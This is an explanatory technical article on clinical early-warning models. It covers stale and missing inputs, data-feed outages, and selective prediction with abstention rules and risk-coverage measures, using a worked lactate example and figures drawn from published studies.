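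When Nie and colleagues extended the forecast to 24 hours, the average error rose only to 0.43. This levelling off fits the drift model, in which an old reading loses most of its predictive value in the first few hours. But their forecasts moved back towards the average during abrupt changes in blood pressure, when staff would most need an accurate value. Errors were higher in the 24 hours before a patient met the dataset's definition of deterioration (about 0.395) than in patients who never met it (0.376).

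### When the gap is itself information

The calculation so far has treated the 14-hour gap as random. But because of informative observation, a long gap can be a sign of a good outcome.

Suppose that by 14:00 doctors would have repeated the test in 80% of patients whose lactate had risen above 2.5, and in 30% of the others. Before taking the gap into account, the chance that hers is raised was 16.4%. By Bayes' rule, the chance given that nobody repeated the test is

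(0.164 × 0.2) / (0.164 × 0.2 + 0.836 × 0.7) = 5%.

Her risk of deterioration then comes to 8.2%, so the system should not send an alert after all.

Now suppose that the link between the laboratory and the model broke at 01:30. Doctors may have repeated the lactate twice since then without either result reaching the model. The absence of a new value is therefore no evidence of what the doctors thought, so the chance of a raised lactate goes back to 16% and her risk to 10.8%. The model receives the same input in both situations, a lactate of 1.4 that is 14 hours old.

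The decision to order a test can reveal a lot about a patient's risk, as data on lactate show. Delord's *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) analysed 11,362 intensive care stays from a public database. Doctors measured lactate in the first 24 hours of 50.6% of these stays. Of the patients with a measurement, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of those without one.

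Much of that difference comes from variables a model already has, such as age, consciousness and kidney function. To account for these, Delord fitted a model to the tested patients, using routine variables but not lactate, and applied it to the untested patients. The model predicted that 12.3% of them would die, but 10.3% did, a gap of about 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17). Among patients with the same routine values, those a doctor chose to test are therefore at higher risk, on average, than those who were not tested.

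Filling in the missing lactates did not remove the error. Delord estimated plausible values for the untested patients from the tested ones, put them into a model that included lactate, and again overstated the risk by 2 points. In simulations, there was essentially no error when the decision to test depended only on variables already in the model, but the error was about 5 points when the decision depended on another sign of illness that the model lacked. Mechanical ventilation was one such sign in the hospital data, where 78% of tested patients were on a ventilator, against 44% of untested patients.

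These figures reflect whether doctors tested at all more than how long ago they tested. On timing, Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, cites a 2018 study of health records by Agniel, Kohane and Weber as evidence that patterns of observation help to predict outcomes. Similarly, Kim and Park (2026), in *ReTAMamba*, found that patients in an American intensive care database who died generally had more frequent and more recent measurements of blood acidity, temperature and blood pressure than survivors.

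The length of a patient's record can also bias a model's predictions. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for early warning models that matches patients with and without an event on time since admission, because a model could otherwise learn that a longer history means a healthier patient.

Sensor readings can be missing for different reasons. Van Rossum and colleagues traced 60% of their missing readings to displaced or disconnected sensors, and note that movement often disturbs wireless measurements in mobile patients. A gap in the heart rate data may therefore mean that the patient is walking to the bathroom, or that a sensor has come off someone who is getting worse. A model trained where gaps usually came from patients walking around will underestimate the risk on a ward where they usually come from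 sensors detaching from deteriorating patients.

### Losing the last twelve hours

Pike's October 2026 preprint comes closest to testing what happens when recent data disappear. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from one institution to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay, then tested them on 43,878 patients at 204 other American hospitals, where 12.3% died.

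Each model received more information about the same patients than the one before. The snapshot model used mainly the latest value of each variable. The trajectory model added trends, severity and variability. The observation-pattern model added the frequency and timing of measurements, and a larger model added more features of both kinds.

To imitate an outage, Pike deleted every measurement from the last 12 hours, recalculated the inputs and ran the models without retraining them. Deleting measurements of any age harms predictions, so Pike also deleted the same number at random from the whole 48 hours. The difference between the two results shows the effect of losing recent measurements in particular.

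Every model did worse without recent measurements than with random deletions. The increase in log loss was smallest for the trajectory model, at 0.007, and largest for the observation-pattern model, at 0.032. The larger increase is more than twice the 0.014 reduction that adding trends to the snapshot model produced on complete records. These increases do not show whether the predicted risks became too high or too low.

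The observation-pattern model's predictions probably worsened most because a 12-hour gap in measurements changed hundreds of its inputs. Besides the missing values, every feature describing how recently and how often staff had measured something took on an unfamiliar value. This model was also the most sensitive to how measurements were spread over time. When Pike kept only a quarter of the measurements, spacing them across the 48 hours instead of choosing them at random lowered the observation-pattern model's log loss by 0.043 and the trajectory model's by 0.007.

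Even on complete records, the gain from using measurement patterns did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Adding them to the model reduced log loss by 0.006 in later patients at the institution that supplied the training data. At the 204 other hospitals there was no clear benefit, and the model did slightly worse with them when every hospital was weighted equally. Pike mentions two other 2026 studies that raise similar doubts, by Yamamoto and colleagues on sepsis deaths and by Zou and colleagues on kidney injury.

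Training on data from many hospitals helped a model benefit from measurement patterns, both at hospitals it had not seen and at the original institution. But when an outage removed the last 12 hours of data, its log loss was still 0.018 higher than that of a trajectory model trained on the same hospitals.

Pike then tried two repairs. Retraining on records thinned to half or a quarter of their measurements restored the observation-pattern model's advantage on similarly thinned records, but made the model worse on complete records, by 0.004 and 0.018 respectively. For the 12-hour loss, Pike reports only recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing the model. Recalibration reduced the deficit from 0.018 to 0.008.

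A hospital could keep a second model for outages, but only if it knew when to switch. Pike also combined the trajectory and observation-pattern predictions, fitting their weights separately for each level of data availability. The observation-pattern model's weight fell from 0.50 on complete records to 0.26 with half the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter.

The deletions were artificial, and all the patients had been in intensive care for at least 48 hours. Ward patients have fewer measurements, so losing 12 hours of data may leave a ward model with almost no recent ones. Pike did not test abstention, so the study does not show how much error a hospital would avoid by withholding scores during an outage.

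### From research data to a live feed

Evidence from systems in live use is scarcer and older. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (*Mind the Performance Gap*, 2021) ran a model at the University of Michigan that estimated each inpatient's daily risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that patients often catch in hospital. Clinicians did not see the scores. The team trained the model on data from a research warehouse, a cleaned copy of the hospital's records that lagged by a day to a week. For live use, they built a faster feed with a delay of less than eight hours.

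On research data from 2019–20 the model had an AUROC of 0.778. Running live in 2020–21, it had 0.767. To find out why, the team later extracted the 2020–21 data again from the research warehouse and got 0.783. The gap between the first two figures then splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011.

The −0.005 is the effect of a year's change in patients and practice, which made ranking slightly easier, and the 0.016 is the effect of using the live feed instead of the warehouse. Both estimates are imprecise because only 188 of the 26,864 hospital stays involved an infection. The 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, and the effect of the feed was not statistically significant either.

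The Brier score rose from 0.163 to 0.186 between the two years on warehouse data, and to 0.189 on the live feed. The change of year therefore accounts for most of the worsening of the predicted probabilities, while the feed seems to have mainly affected the ranking.

Some discrepancies between the two data sources came from timing. Flags for abnormal laboratory results could appear up to a day after the results, and doctors often changed or cancelled medication orders. The team therefore replaced orders with records of administered drugs, which arrive later but change less. In an analysis of the first months, replacing the live medication history with the warehouse version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, more than any other substitution. Replacing laboratory results or vital signs made almost no difference.

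The live system produced no scores on 10 of the 356 days because a problem with the feed that reports admissions, transfers and discharges stopped it from running. Ötles and colleagues compared each stay's highest live score with its highest score from warehouse data. The two scores differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 46 stays. In 41 of those stays, the system had failed on many days.

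Those 41 differences probably reflect missing scores more than bad ones. If a patient's risk peaked on a day when the system did not run, the live record lacks that peak. In effect, the system abstained by accident, for reasons unrelated to how reliable its predictions would have been.

A feed failure is harder to notice when the system keeps running. If software carries the last values forward, scores still arrive on time and look unusually steady. Keoliya and colleagues propose judging early warning models partly by how little their scores fluctuate over ten-minute windows, since erratic scores undermine trust. A model with frozen inputs would get a perfect result on that measure because its score would not change.

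### Models that use the age of their inputs

The most direct fix is to give the model the time since each variable was last measured, usually with a flag for whether it was measured in the current hour. The model can then learn that a lactate of 1.4 is less informative after 14 hours than after one.

Researchers have also built models that rely less on a value as it ages. An early example is GRU-D, a neural network that Che, Purushotham and colleagues published in 2018. It processes a patient's record step by step and learns a rate of decay for each variable. When a value is missing, GRU-D starts from the last measurement and moves it towards the variable's average as time passes, much as the drift formula does. Its internal summary of the patient also decays over time.

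Two models from 2026, one by Kim and Park and the other by Nie and colleagues, instead give each value a reliability weight. A value from the current hour has a weight of 1. The weight of a carried-forward value falls with its age a as e^(−λa), as in Heinrich's currency formula, but the models learn the decline rate λ for each variable. Kim and Park's model uses the weights when it averages a patient's data over one, two and four hours, so older values count less.

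Kim and Park tested how well their model predicted deaths in three intensive care databases. Its AUROC ranged from 0.793 to 0.861, which was 0.007 to 0.016 higher than GRU-D's. Removing the reliability weights lowered the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.024. The weights therefore help, but the gain is small compared with the differences in AUROC between hospitals in most external tests.

In the forecasts by Nie and colleagues, adding measurement flags and the age of each reading to the plain values hardly changed the average error (by less than 0.00003). Five of their six vital signs had a new reading in more than 89% of hours, so the ages were usually zero and added little information. The result doesn't carry over to lactate on a ward, which is measured much less often.

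The learned rates combine how quickly a value goes out of date with what a long gap implies about the patient, so they are not shelf lives. In Kim and Park's model, the weight given to vital signs decayed faster than the weight given to laboratory values, as one would expect, but only 24% faster. The average gap between measurements was about 1.2 hours for vital signs and 6.3 hours for laboratory values. The model had learned whatever rates best predicted death under the measurement practices in its training data, and the two effects cannot be separated afterwards.

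Age-aware models fix the error at the start of this section. Given the drift formula and a correct τ, a model would use the midnight lactate to estimate an expected current value of 1.73, with a wide spread, and would return a risk of 10.8% instead of 7%. One could argue that nothing more is needed, because if 10.8% is the true average risk of patients with such data, the system can alert on it like any other score.

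That argument holds only while measurement habits stay the same as in the training data. If doctors stop repeating lactates for a new reason, or a data feed fails, the ages of the inputs no longer mean what they did then. In Pike's experiment, the models with the most information about timing lost the most accuracy when recent data disappeared. Using age as an input therefore makes a model more accurate in normal conditions but can make it lose more accuracy during a failure. A separate rule that uses age to decide whether to release the score can catch such cases if it does not depend on the same learned habits.

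A correct average is also a poor substitute for a new measurement. In the example, 10.8% is the average across a large group of patients at 7% and a smaller group at 30%, and a blood test would show which group the patient belongs to. A nurse who sees 10.8% cannot tell whether it comes from current data or from averaging the two groups.

The probabilities from these models may not be accurate enough to act on in any case. Kim and Park's model had the best calibration of the eleven they compared on one database, but its predicted risks still differed from the observed frequencies by 22 percentage points on average. A 10% threshold is of little use with errors that large. Nie and colleagues judged the risk scores from their forecasts too inaccurate for deployment. They recommend that a future live system display its uncertainty and be able to abstain, or refer the case to staff, when inputs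 are unlike those in the training data.

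## Selective prediction and the trade-off between risk and coverage

So far the ward system could only send an alert or stay silent at 14:00. If it could also abstain, it might withhold the patient's score because her lactate result is 14 hours old. Before allowing this, the hospital would want to know how many predictions it would give up and how many errors it would avoid. It can estimate both from past patients whose outcomes it knows.

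### A predictor and a selector

A selective model consists of a predictor, f, which turns a patient's data x into a prediction, and a selector, g, which returns 1 to release the prediction or 0 to withhold it. Most selectors calculate a score for each case, such as the predictor's confidence, and compare it with a cutoff. A stricter cutoff releases fewer predictions.

For a test on N past cases, let ℓᵢ be the loss on case i, for instance 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. Then

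coverage = Σ g(xᵢ) / N

selective risk = Σ ℓᵢ g(xᵢ) / Σ g(xᵢ).

If the system releases 940 of 1,000 predictions and 47 of them are wrong, coverage is 94% and selective risk is 5%. Any wrong predictions among the 60 withheld do not count towards selective risk.

A predicted risk of 7% is neither right nor wrong for a single patient, so the hospital has to decide what counts as an error. It can judge the resulting decision, counting false alerts and deteriorations without an alert as errors, or it can use the Brier score or log loss as ℓ, neither of which needs an alert threshold. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing for different loss functions because plain accuracy often fails when one outcome is much more common than the other.

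The idea of abstention predates medical prediction software by decades. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 for machines that recognise written characters, and returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. El-Yaniv and Wiener recast the problem in terms of risk and coverage in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) called for medical models that can say "I don't know". They noted that four of the most widely cited medical machine learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. To show the uncertainty such models leave out, they trained a simple heart disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of one dataset and compared its predictions for two patients. The average predicted risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviations were 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points.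 They would seek more information about the second patient before making a decision.

Kompa and colleagues distinguish this instability from the uncertainty expressed by the probability itself, which is greatest near 50%. Neither would necessarily reveal the problem with the ward patient's score. Her 7% is far from 50%, and a thousand retrained models could give nearly the same score because they would all receive the same lactate of 1.4.

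### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 predictions by confidence and divides them into four bands of 250. The most confident band contains 5 errors, and the next three contain 15, 30 and 50. The hospital can release only the most confident band, or add the others one at a time.

| Released | Coverage | Errors released | Selective risk | Error rate in the band just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
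| Top band | 25% | 5 | 2% | 2% |
| Top two | 50% | 20 | 4% | 6% |
| Top three | 75% | 50 | 6.7% | 12% |
| All four | 100% | 100 | 10% | 20% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Its usefulness depends on how it compares with the curves for random abstention and perfect ranking. If the system abstained at random, its risk would stay at about 10% at every level of coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains. If its confidence scores ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, it could release 900 predictions without an error, and the risk would rise to 10% as it released the last 100.

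No real ward model can match the second curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, divide the shortfall into five parts: chance in the outcomes, the model's limited accuracy, wrong ordering of the cases, small samples, and problems in deployment such as dataset shift. Recalibration usually cannot fix the ordering. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, points out that adjustments that preserve the order of the scores leave the ordering error unchanged. The system would still release the same predictions at each level of coverage.

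Drawing a curve requires a score with many possible values. An age limit of 6 hours on lactate only passes or blocks a prediction, so it gives a single point. The hospital could get more points by testing limits of 12 and 24 hours.

Dong (2026), in *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning*, measured the trade-off between risk and coverage in a model that assigns breast tumours to five molecular subtypes from three sets of molecular measurements. The model was trained on 612 patients and tested on 263 others. The selector withheld predictions for the cases with the highest entropy, in which the model spread its probability most evenly over the subtypes. Accuracy was 0.787 at full coverage and 0.939 at half coverage.

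| Coverage, invented model | Selective risk | Coverage, Dong's model | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 21.3% |
| 75% | 6.7% | 70% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 4% | 50% | 6.1% |
| 25% | 2% | 30% | 3.8% |

At half coverage, the invented model's error rate falls by 60% and the tumour model's by 71%. Random abstention left the tumour model's accuracy at about 0.787, so the gain came from how the cases were ordered. The ordering was useful even though the tumour model's probabilities were poorly calibrated. The model's expected calibration error was 0.173, which means its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average.

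The exact figures would not hold at another hospital, or perhaps even in another sample of the same patients. A risk of 6.1% corresponds to about 8 errors in 131 patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 12%. The task also avoids the main difficulties of a ward model, because a tumour's subtype doesn't change within hours and the full-coverage test used complete data. The study provides good evidence that a model's errors can cluster among its least confident predictions, but no evidence on whether a model becomes less confident when its inputs are old.

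### Chow's rule

A curve shows which combinations of risk and coverage are available. Choosing among them requires judging how harmful an abstention is compared with an error.

Give a correct prediction a cost of 0, an error a cost of 1 and an abstention a cost of c, somewhere between 0 and 1. If a prediction has a probability p of being wrong, releasing it costs p on average. Withholding it costs c whatever the outcome. The cheaper choice is therefore to abstain when

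p > c.

This is Chow's rule. If an error takes up 20 minutes of staff time and an abstention takes up 3, c is 0.15. If an abstention takes up only 2 minutes, c is 0.10. The burden of an abstention depends on what staff do next, which varies a great deal.

In the four-band example, the bands have error rates of 2%, 6%, 12% and 20%. At c = 0.15 the rule withholds predictions only in the last band, and at c = 0.10 it withholds them in the last two.

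| Released | Total cost at c = 0.15 | Total cost at c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Top 750 | 87.5 | 75 |
| Top 500 | 95 | 70 |
| Top 250 | 117.5 | 80 |

The hospital should withhold the last band of predictions, because 20% of them are wrong, which is above the 0.15 penalty for abstaining. The model's overall risk of 10% is below that penalty, but it doesn't justify releasing everything because it also includes the more reliable predictions.

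A hospital may find it easier to set a maximum risk than to weigh an abstention against an error. Kompa and colleagues note that either kind of rule can be converted into the other. If errors occur evenly within the third band, a hospital with a 5% risk limit could release the top two bands and about 71 predictions from the third, for a coverage of 57%. It would then release some predictions with a 12% chance of error and withhold others with the same chance, which would implicitly set c at 0.12.

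For the ward patient, whether the rule releases the prediction can depend on whether the error probability accounts for the age of her lactate. The system is about to stay silent. If the 1.4 were current, silence would have a 7% chance of being wrong, and the rule would release the prediction at both c = 0.10 and c = 0.15. Allowing for 14 hours of drift raises that chance to 10.8%, so the rule still releases the prediction at c = 0.15 but withholds it at c = 0.10.

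In this form, the rule treats a missed deterioration and a false alert as equally bad. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, observe that one error is usually worse than the other, and that many abstention methods either ignore the difference or require the hospital to specify how bad each error is. Ignoring the difference would be dangerous on a ward, because at c = 0.15 the rule would withhold every alert for a patient whose risk is below 85%. For example, it would withhold an alert for a patient with a 30% risk, because that alert has a 70% chance of being false.

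An alert threshold of 10% makes sense only if a missed deterioration is nine times as harmful as a false alert. Suppose a false alert has a loss of 1, a missed deterioration 9 and an abstention 0.8. For a patient with risk r, the expected loss is 9r without an alert and 1 − r with one. The system should abstain when both exceed 0.8, which happens at risks between 8.9% and 20%.

| Predicted risk | Cost of silence | Cost of an alert | Cost of abstaining | Best choice |
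|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.80 | Silence |
| 10.8% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Abstain |
| 30% | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Alert |

With these penalties, the doubtful cases lie around the alert threshold, not 50%. A selector that measures confidence by distance from 50% would therefore withhold the wrong predictions. If the penalty for abstaining were 0.9 or more, the system should never abstain because a case is doubtful, since either silence or an alert would always have an equal or lower expected penalty.

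### The area under the curve and its faults

Researchers who compare many selectors usually want one number for each. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. With N predictions sorted from most to least confident,

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where R_k is the error rate among the first k. Lower is better. If errors occur evenly within each band, the invented model has an AURC of 4.8%. Random abstention would give 10%, and perfect ordering 0.5%.

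AURC gives confident errors a very large weight. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites it as a weighted sum of errors. Among 1,000 predictions, an error in the most confident one counts about 11 times as much as an error in the 500th, because the most confident prediction is in every released set and the smallest sets contain few others. If that prediction is wrong, selective risk starts at 100%.

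Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this weighting can reverse a comparison between two methods. On a standard set of small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and better at ranking its errors below its correct predictions, yet had a worse AURC because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled photographs. A patient record with the wrong outcome could have the same effect.

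Traub and colleagues address the problem with a generalized risk, which divides the released errors by all cases, including those withheld. In the four-band example, this risk is 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 10% at the four levels of coverage. The area under its curve, AUGRC, is 3.1%, compared with 5% for random abstention and 0.5% for perfect ordering. An error in the case ranked first now counts about twice as much as one in the case ranked 500th. Subtracting the best possible AURC from the original AURC, or rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1, does not solve the problem.

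The choice of measure affects which methods look best. When the team ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. Both measures give the most weight to confident errors, which are arguably the most dangerous because no reasonable cutoff would stop them, but with AURC a few bad labels can determine the result.

Neither area is a good basis for choosing a cutoff, because both include coverage levels that a hospital would never use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how a method that does well at 50–70% coverage can have the better area and still miss more critical cases at 80%. A hospital that plans to release about 80% of its scores should compare methods at that level.

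Published areas can also differ because of how they are calculated. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over random orderings when several cases have the same confidence, so the result does not depend on how the file is sorted. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports the average of five test runs, each with its own calibration, and warns that pooling their predictions into one curve can give a noticeably different area.

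AURC, when based on a simple error count, also ignores how much harm each error does. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *UtilityBench* that systems whose errors are equally frequent and in the same order can still differ in value if some errors do more harm. They weighted errors on each of 15,000 questions by severity, based mainly on language models' comparisons of how serious a mistake would be, and tested 20 language models. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 92% for Gemini, and its overall utility score was lower (0.73 compared with 0.82). The weights are rough and the questions have little in common with work on a ward, but the result shows that a better predictor can be a worse selective model.

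### Rare outcomes

A system that has become useless can still have a low selective risk, even at a sensible level of coverage. In the earlier example of 1,000 inpatients, 20 deteriorate and 12 of the ward model's 60 alerts are correct. Its 48 false alerts and 8 missed patients give an error rate of 5.6% at full coverage.

A selector that releases only the 800 predictions with the lowest risk gives a coverage of 80%. Only 4 of these 800 patients deteriorate, and the error rate on released predictions falls tenfold, to 0.5%. The other 16 patients who deteriorate are among the 200 whose predictions are withheld. The model would have sent correct alerts for 12 of them, but the selective system sends no alerts at all.

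An ordinary confidence score produces this selection. Few ward patients have a predicted risk above 50%, so ranking predictions from most to least confident amounts to ranking patients from healthiest to sickest. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) found a similar pattern in image classification, where images from a deliberately rare class were among the last images accepted by a standard confidence score.

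Selective prediction also reduces detections in real data. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* tested a model that predicts which university students will withdraw from a course. Cutting coverage from 100% to 50% lowered the error rate from 18.6% to 10.6% and raised the share of alerts that were correct from 72% to 89%. But the share of all withdrawing students that the model identified fell from 47% to 24%. About a quarter of these students withdrew, which makes withdrawal far more common than deterioration on a ward, so detections can be lost even when the outcome is not very rare.

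*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract and found that accuracy rose from 0.683 at full coverage to 0.852 at 25%. Sensitivity among the retained cases rose from 46% to 61%, but that figure excludes the abnormal cases that the system withheld. The published rates imply that automated predictions at 25% coverage identified only about 13% of all abnormal cases. The study accordingly describes the method as a way to pick out confidently normal cases and send the remaining 75% to experts.

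### What to report alongside the curve

The most important addition is a count of the events among patients whose predictions were withheld. In the ward example, 16 of the 20 events occurred in this group, a rate of 8%, compared with 0.5% among patients whose predictions were released. Sensitivity should also use all 20 events as its denominator. The hospital can calculate it twice, first counting all 16 events in the withheld group as missed, then counting those that staff identify by other means as detected.

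Net benefit combines correct and false alerts in one figure. For N patients and an alert threshold t, it is

net benefit = (true alerts / N) − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t).

At a threshold of 10%, the last factor is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel out one correct alert. The table applies this to the ward and gives the result per 1,000 patients.

| System | Coverage | Error rate on released predictions | Events detected, of 20 | Net benefit per 1,000 |
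|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alerts | 100% | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Ward model, no abstention | 100% | 5.6% | 12 | 6.7 |
| Releases 800, nobody reviews the rest | 80% | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Releases 800, staff treat the other 200 as alerts | 80% | 0.5% | 16 | −4.4 |

The ward model without abstention has the highest error rate and the highest net benefit. Having staff respond to all 200 patients whose predictions are withheld finds four more events but also creates 184 false alarms, which makes it worse than having no model. A brief chart review might be less of a burden than a full response. This form of abstention would beat the ordinary ward model only if reviewing a patient who turns out to be stable were less than about 46% as burdensome as a false alarm.

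A hospital that cannot agree on how much weight to give each outcome can set separate limits on misses and false alerts. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) studies how to meet both limits with as few abstentions as possible. The ward model misses 40% of the patients who deteriorate and sends false alerts for 4.9% of the others. If the limits were 20% and 5%, lowering the alert threshold would reduce the misses but soon produce too many false alerts. Withholding some predictions with intermediate risk scores could satisfy both limits. The hospital would still have to count the patients who deteriorate after their predictions are withheld, since meeting the limits does not mean that anyone has found them.

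Another approach is to choose which cases to abstain on by the effect on a clinical measure instead of accuracy. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, use calibrated probabilities to estimate how abstaining on a case would change, for example, sensitivity at a fixed specificity (the share of patients without the event for whom the system raises no alert). This suits rare outcomes better, but it depends on probabilities that may be wrong when inputs are old.

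Few medical imaging studies report enough to judge an abstention rule, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026). Many give accuracy before and after abstention without the coverage. The paper reports both for a test on 1,000 brain images. The system withheld 12 of its 34 wrong predictions and 6 correct ones, which lowered the error rate from 3.40% to 2.24%. A perfect selector that withheld 18 predictions would have lowered it to 1.63%. Alshamlan treats the result as exploratory because there is no record of which data the team used to set the cutoffs, and the full risk-coverage curve can't be drawn because the probabilities are missing.

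The same study shows why each outcome needs its own figures. A second model, which graded tumours, had an accuracy of 74% but correctly classified only 9% of the low-grade ones. Labelling every tumour "high grade" would have given an accuracy of 79%.

Overall coverage can also hide differences between patients. Rabanser and Papernot warn that selective models may abstain more often for some groups, and that an institution could claim uncertainty as an excuse not to serve people. A limit on the age of lactate results would mostly withhold scores from patients whose doctors seldom order the test. If one ward draws blood every morning and another only on request, the hospital should report coverage and withheld events for each ward separately.

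## Methods for deciding when a model should abstain

Selectors differ mainly in the information they use, so one can accept a score that another rejects. The table shows the results of applying seven selectors to the ward patient's 14:00 score, first as if her lactate of 1.4 were ten minutes old and then with its real age of 14 hours. All the figures are invented.

| Selector | Lactate 10 minutes old | Lactate 14 hours old |
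|---|---|---|
| Age limit of 6 hours on lactate | Release | Withhold |
| The model's own probability | 7%, release | 7%, release |
| Disagreement among five models | 6.4–7.6%, release | 6.4–7.6%, release |
| Unusual-input detector, limit 6 | 0.7, release | 0.7, release |
| Selector trained with the model, without ages | Release | Release |
| Learning to defer, without ages | Release | Release |
| Chance that a new lactate would change the alert, limit 10% | 0%, release | 16%, withhold |

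Five of the seven give the same result both times, because nothing they measure depends on the age of the lactate.

### Age limits

An age limit releases a score only if every named input is within its shelf life. For inputs j with ages aⱼ and limits Lⱼ,

g = 1 if aⱼ ≤ Lⱼ for every named input, and 0 otherwise.

The age-limit rule needs no outcome data or second model. For the ward patient, it withholds the score because the lactate result is 14 hours old and the limit is 6. Any nurse can check the log entry ("lactate, 14 h, limit 6 h") against the chart.

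*MedAgentBench* (2025) tests language models on tasks in a simulated record system. Two of its tasks include limits, written in plain words, on how old a result can be. In one, the model must find a patient's latest magnesium result from the past 24 hours, or answer −1 if there is none. In the other, it must find the last haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, and order a new test if the result is more than a year old. Some insulin pumps limit the age of glucose readings to minutes.

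An age limit detects a stale input whatever the cause, including a feed failure, but only after the limit has passed. If the link to the bedside monitors breaks at 01:30 and the limit for heart rates is 4 hours, the system will keep releasing scores until about 05:30. An age limit also does not detect changes in the patient's condition within that time. If a patient starts to bleed at 13:45, a heart rate from 13:40 is still within the limit even though it predates the bleed.

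Under a six-hour age limit, a lactate that is 5 hours 59 minutes old passes and one that is two minutes older fails, although the chance of a raised lactate is practically the same. Each added limit also makes the model abstain more often. If each of five inputs is within its limit 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, all five are within their limits only 77% of the time. Inputs from the same blood draw tend to expire together, which reduces the number of extra abstentions, but a hospital should still set limits only for inputs that can affect the decision.

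A more serious fault is that an age limit on test results ignores the rest of the chart. A patient with a breathing rate of 35 and falling blood pressure needs an alert whatever her lactate is, but a strict limit would block it if the lactate result were too old. The hospital can avoid this by letting all alerts through and applying the limit only when the system would not alert, so that the limit blocks only false reassurance.

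### The model's own probability

Most selectors in the research literature use the probability that the model already produces. A common score is the entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at 0% and 100%. The patient's 7% has an entropy of 0.37, so a selector of this kind would treat it as fairly confident. Her 7% also lies outside the doubtful range around the alert threshold, which ran from 8.9% to 20% with the penalties used earlier.

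This selector needs only the probability that the model already produces, and it detects cases that are hard to decide given the inputs. It misses any problem that leaves the inputs looking normal. Since the ward model does not use the age of the lactate result, no cutoff on the probability could release the patient's score when the result is new and withhold it when the same result is old.

Adding the age of the lactate measurement to the model helps in some cases. In the earlier drift example, an age-aware model returned 10.8%, which falls inside the doubtful range. But that happened only because the patient's average risk moved towards the threshold, which may not happen in other cases.

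### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is several versions of a model that developers train from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. Suppose five versions of the ward model estimate the patient's risk at 6.4%, 6.8%, 7.0%, 7.2% and 7.6%. For a second patient, who has a rare combination of illnesses, they estimate 2%, 4%, 7%, 9% and 13%. The average is 7% for both patients, but the versions have not learned a consistent pattern that applies to the second patient, and the 13% estimate would trigger an alert.

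The entropy of the average prediction is 0.37 for both patients, so it doesn't separate them. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the five separate entropies. It is about 0.0002 for the ward patient and 0.017 for the other, nearly a hundred times as much.

Disagreement between versions of the model helps identify patients unlike those in the training data, because the versions tend to extrapolate differently. It can't detect that the lactate value is out of date, because every version receives the same 1.4.

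Training five models takes about five times as much compute as training one. Rabanser describes a substitute that takes less compute. It compares versions of the model saved during a single training run, and Rabanser reports results as good as those of the leading methods.

### Detectors of unusual inputs

A detector of unusual inputs ignores the prediction and measures how far a patient's data lie from the training data. A standard measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

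d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m),

where x is the patient's data, m the average of the training patients and S their covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and which variables move together. Take just two variables. Suppose heart rates in the training data average 82 with a standard deviation of 15, lactates average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the correlation between them is 0.4. If the ward patient's pulse is 88, her 1.4 gives a distance of 0.7. For normally distributed data, 95% of training patients fall below 6, so she looks entirely typical.

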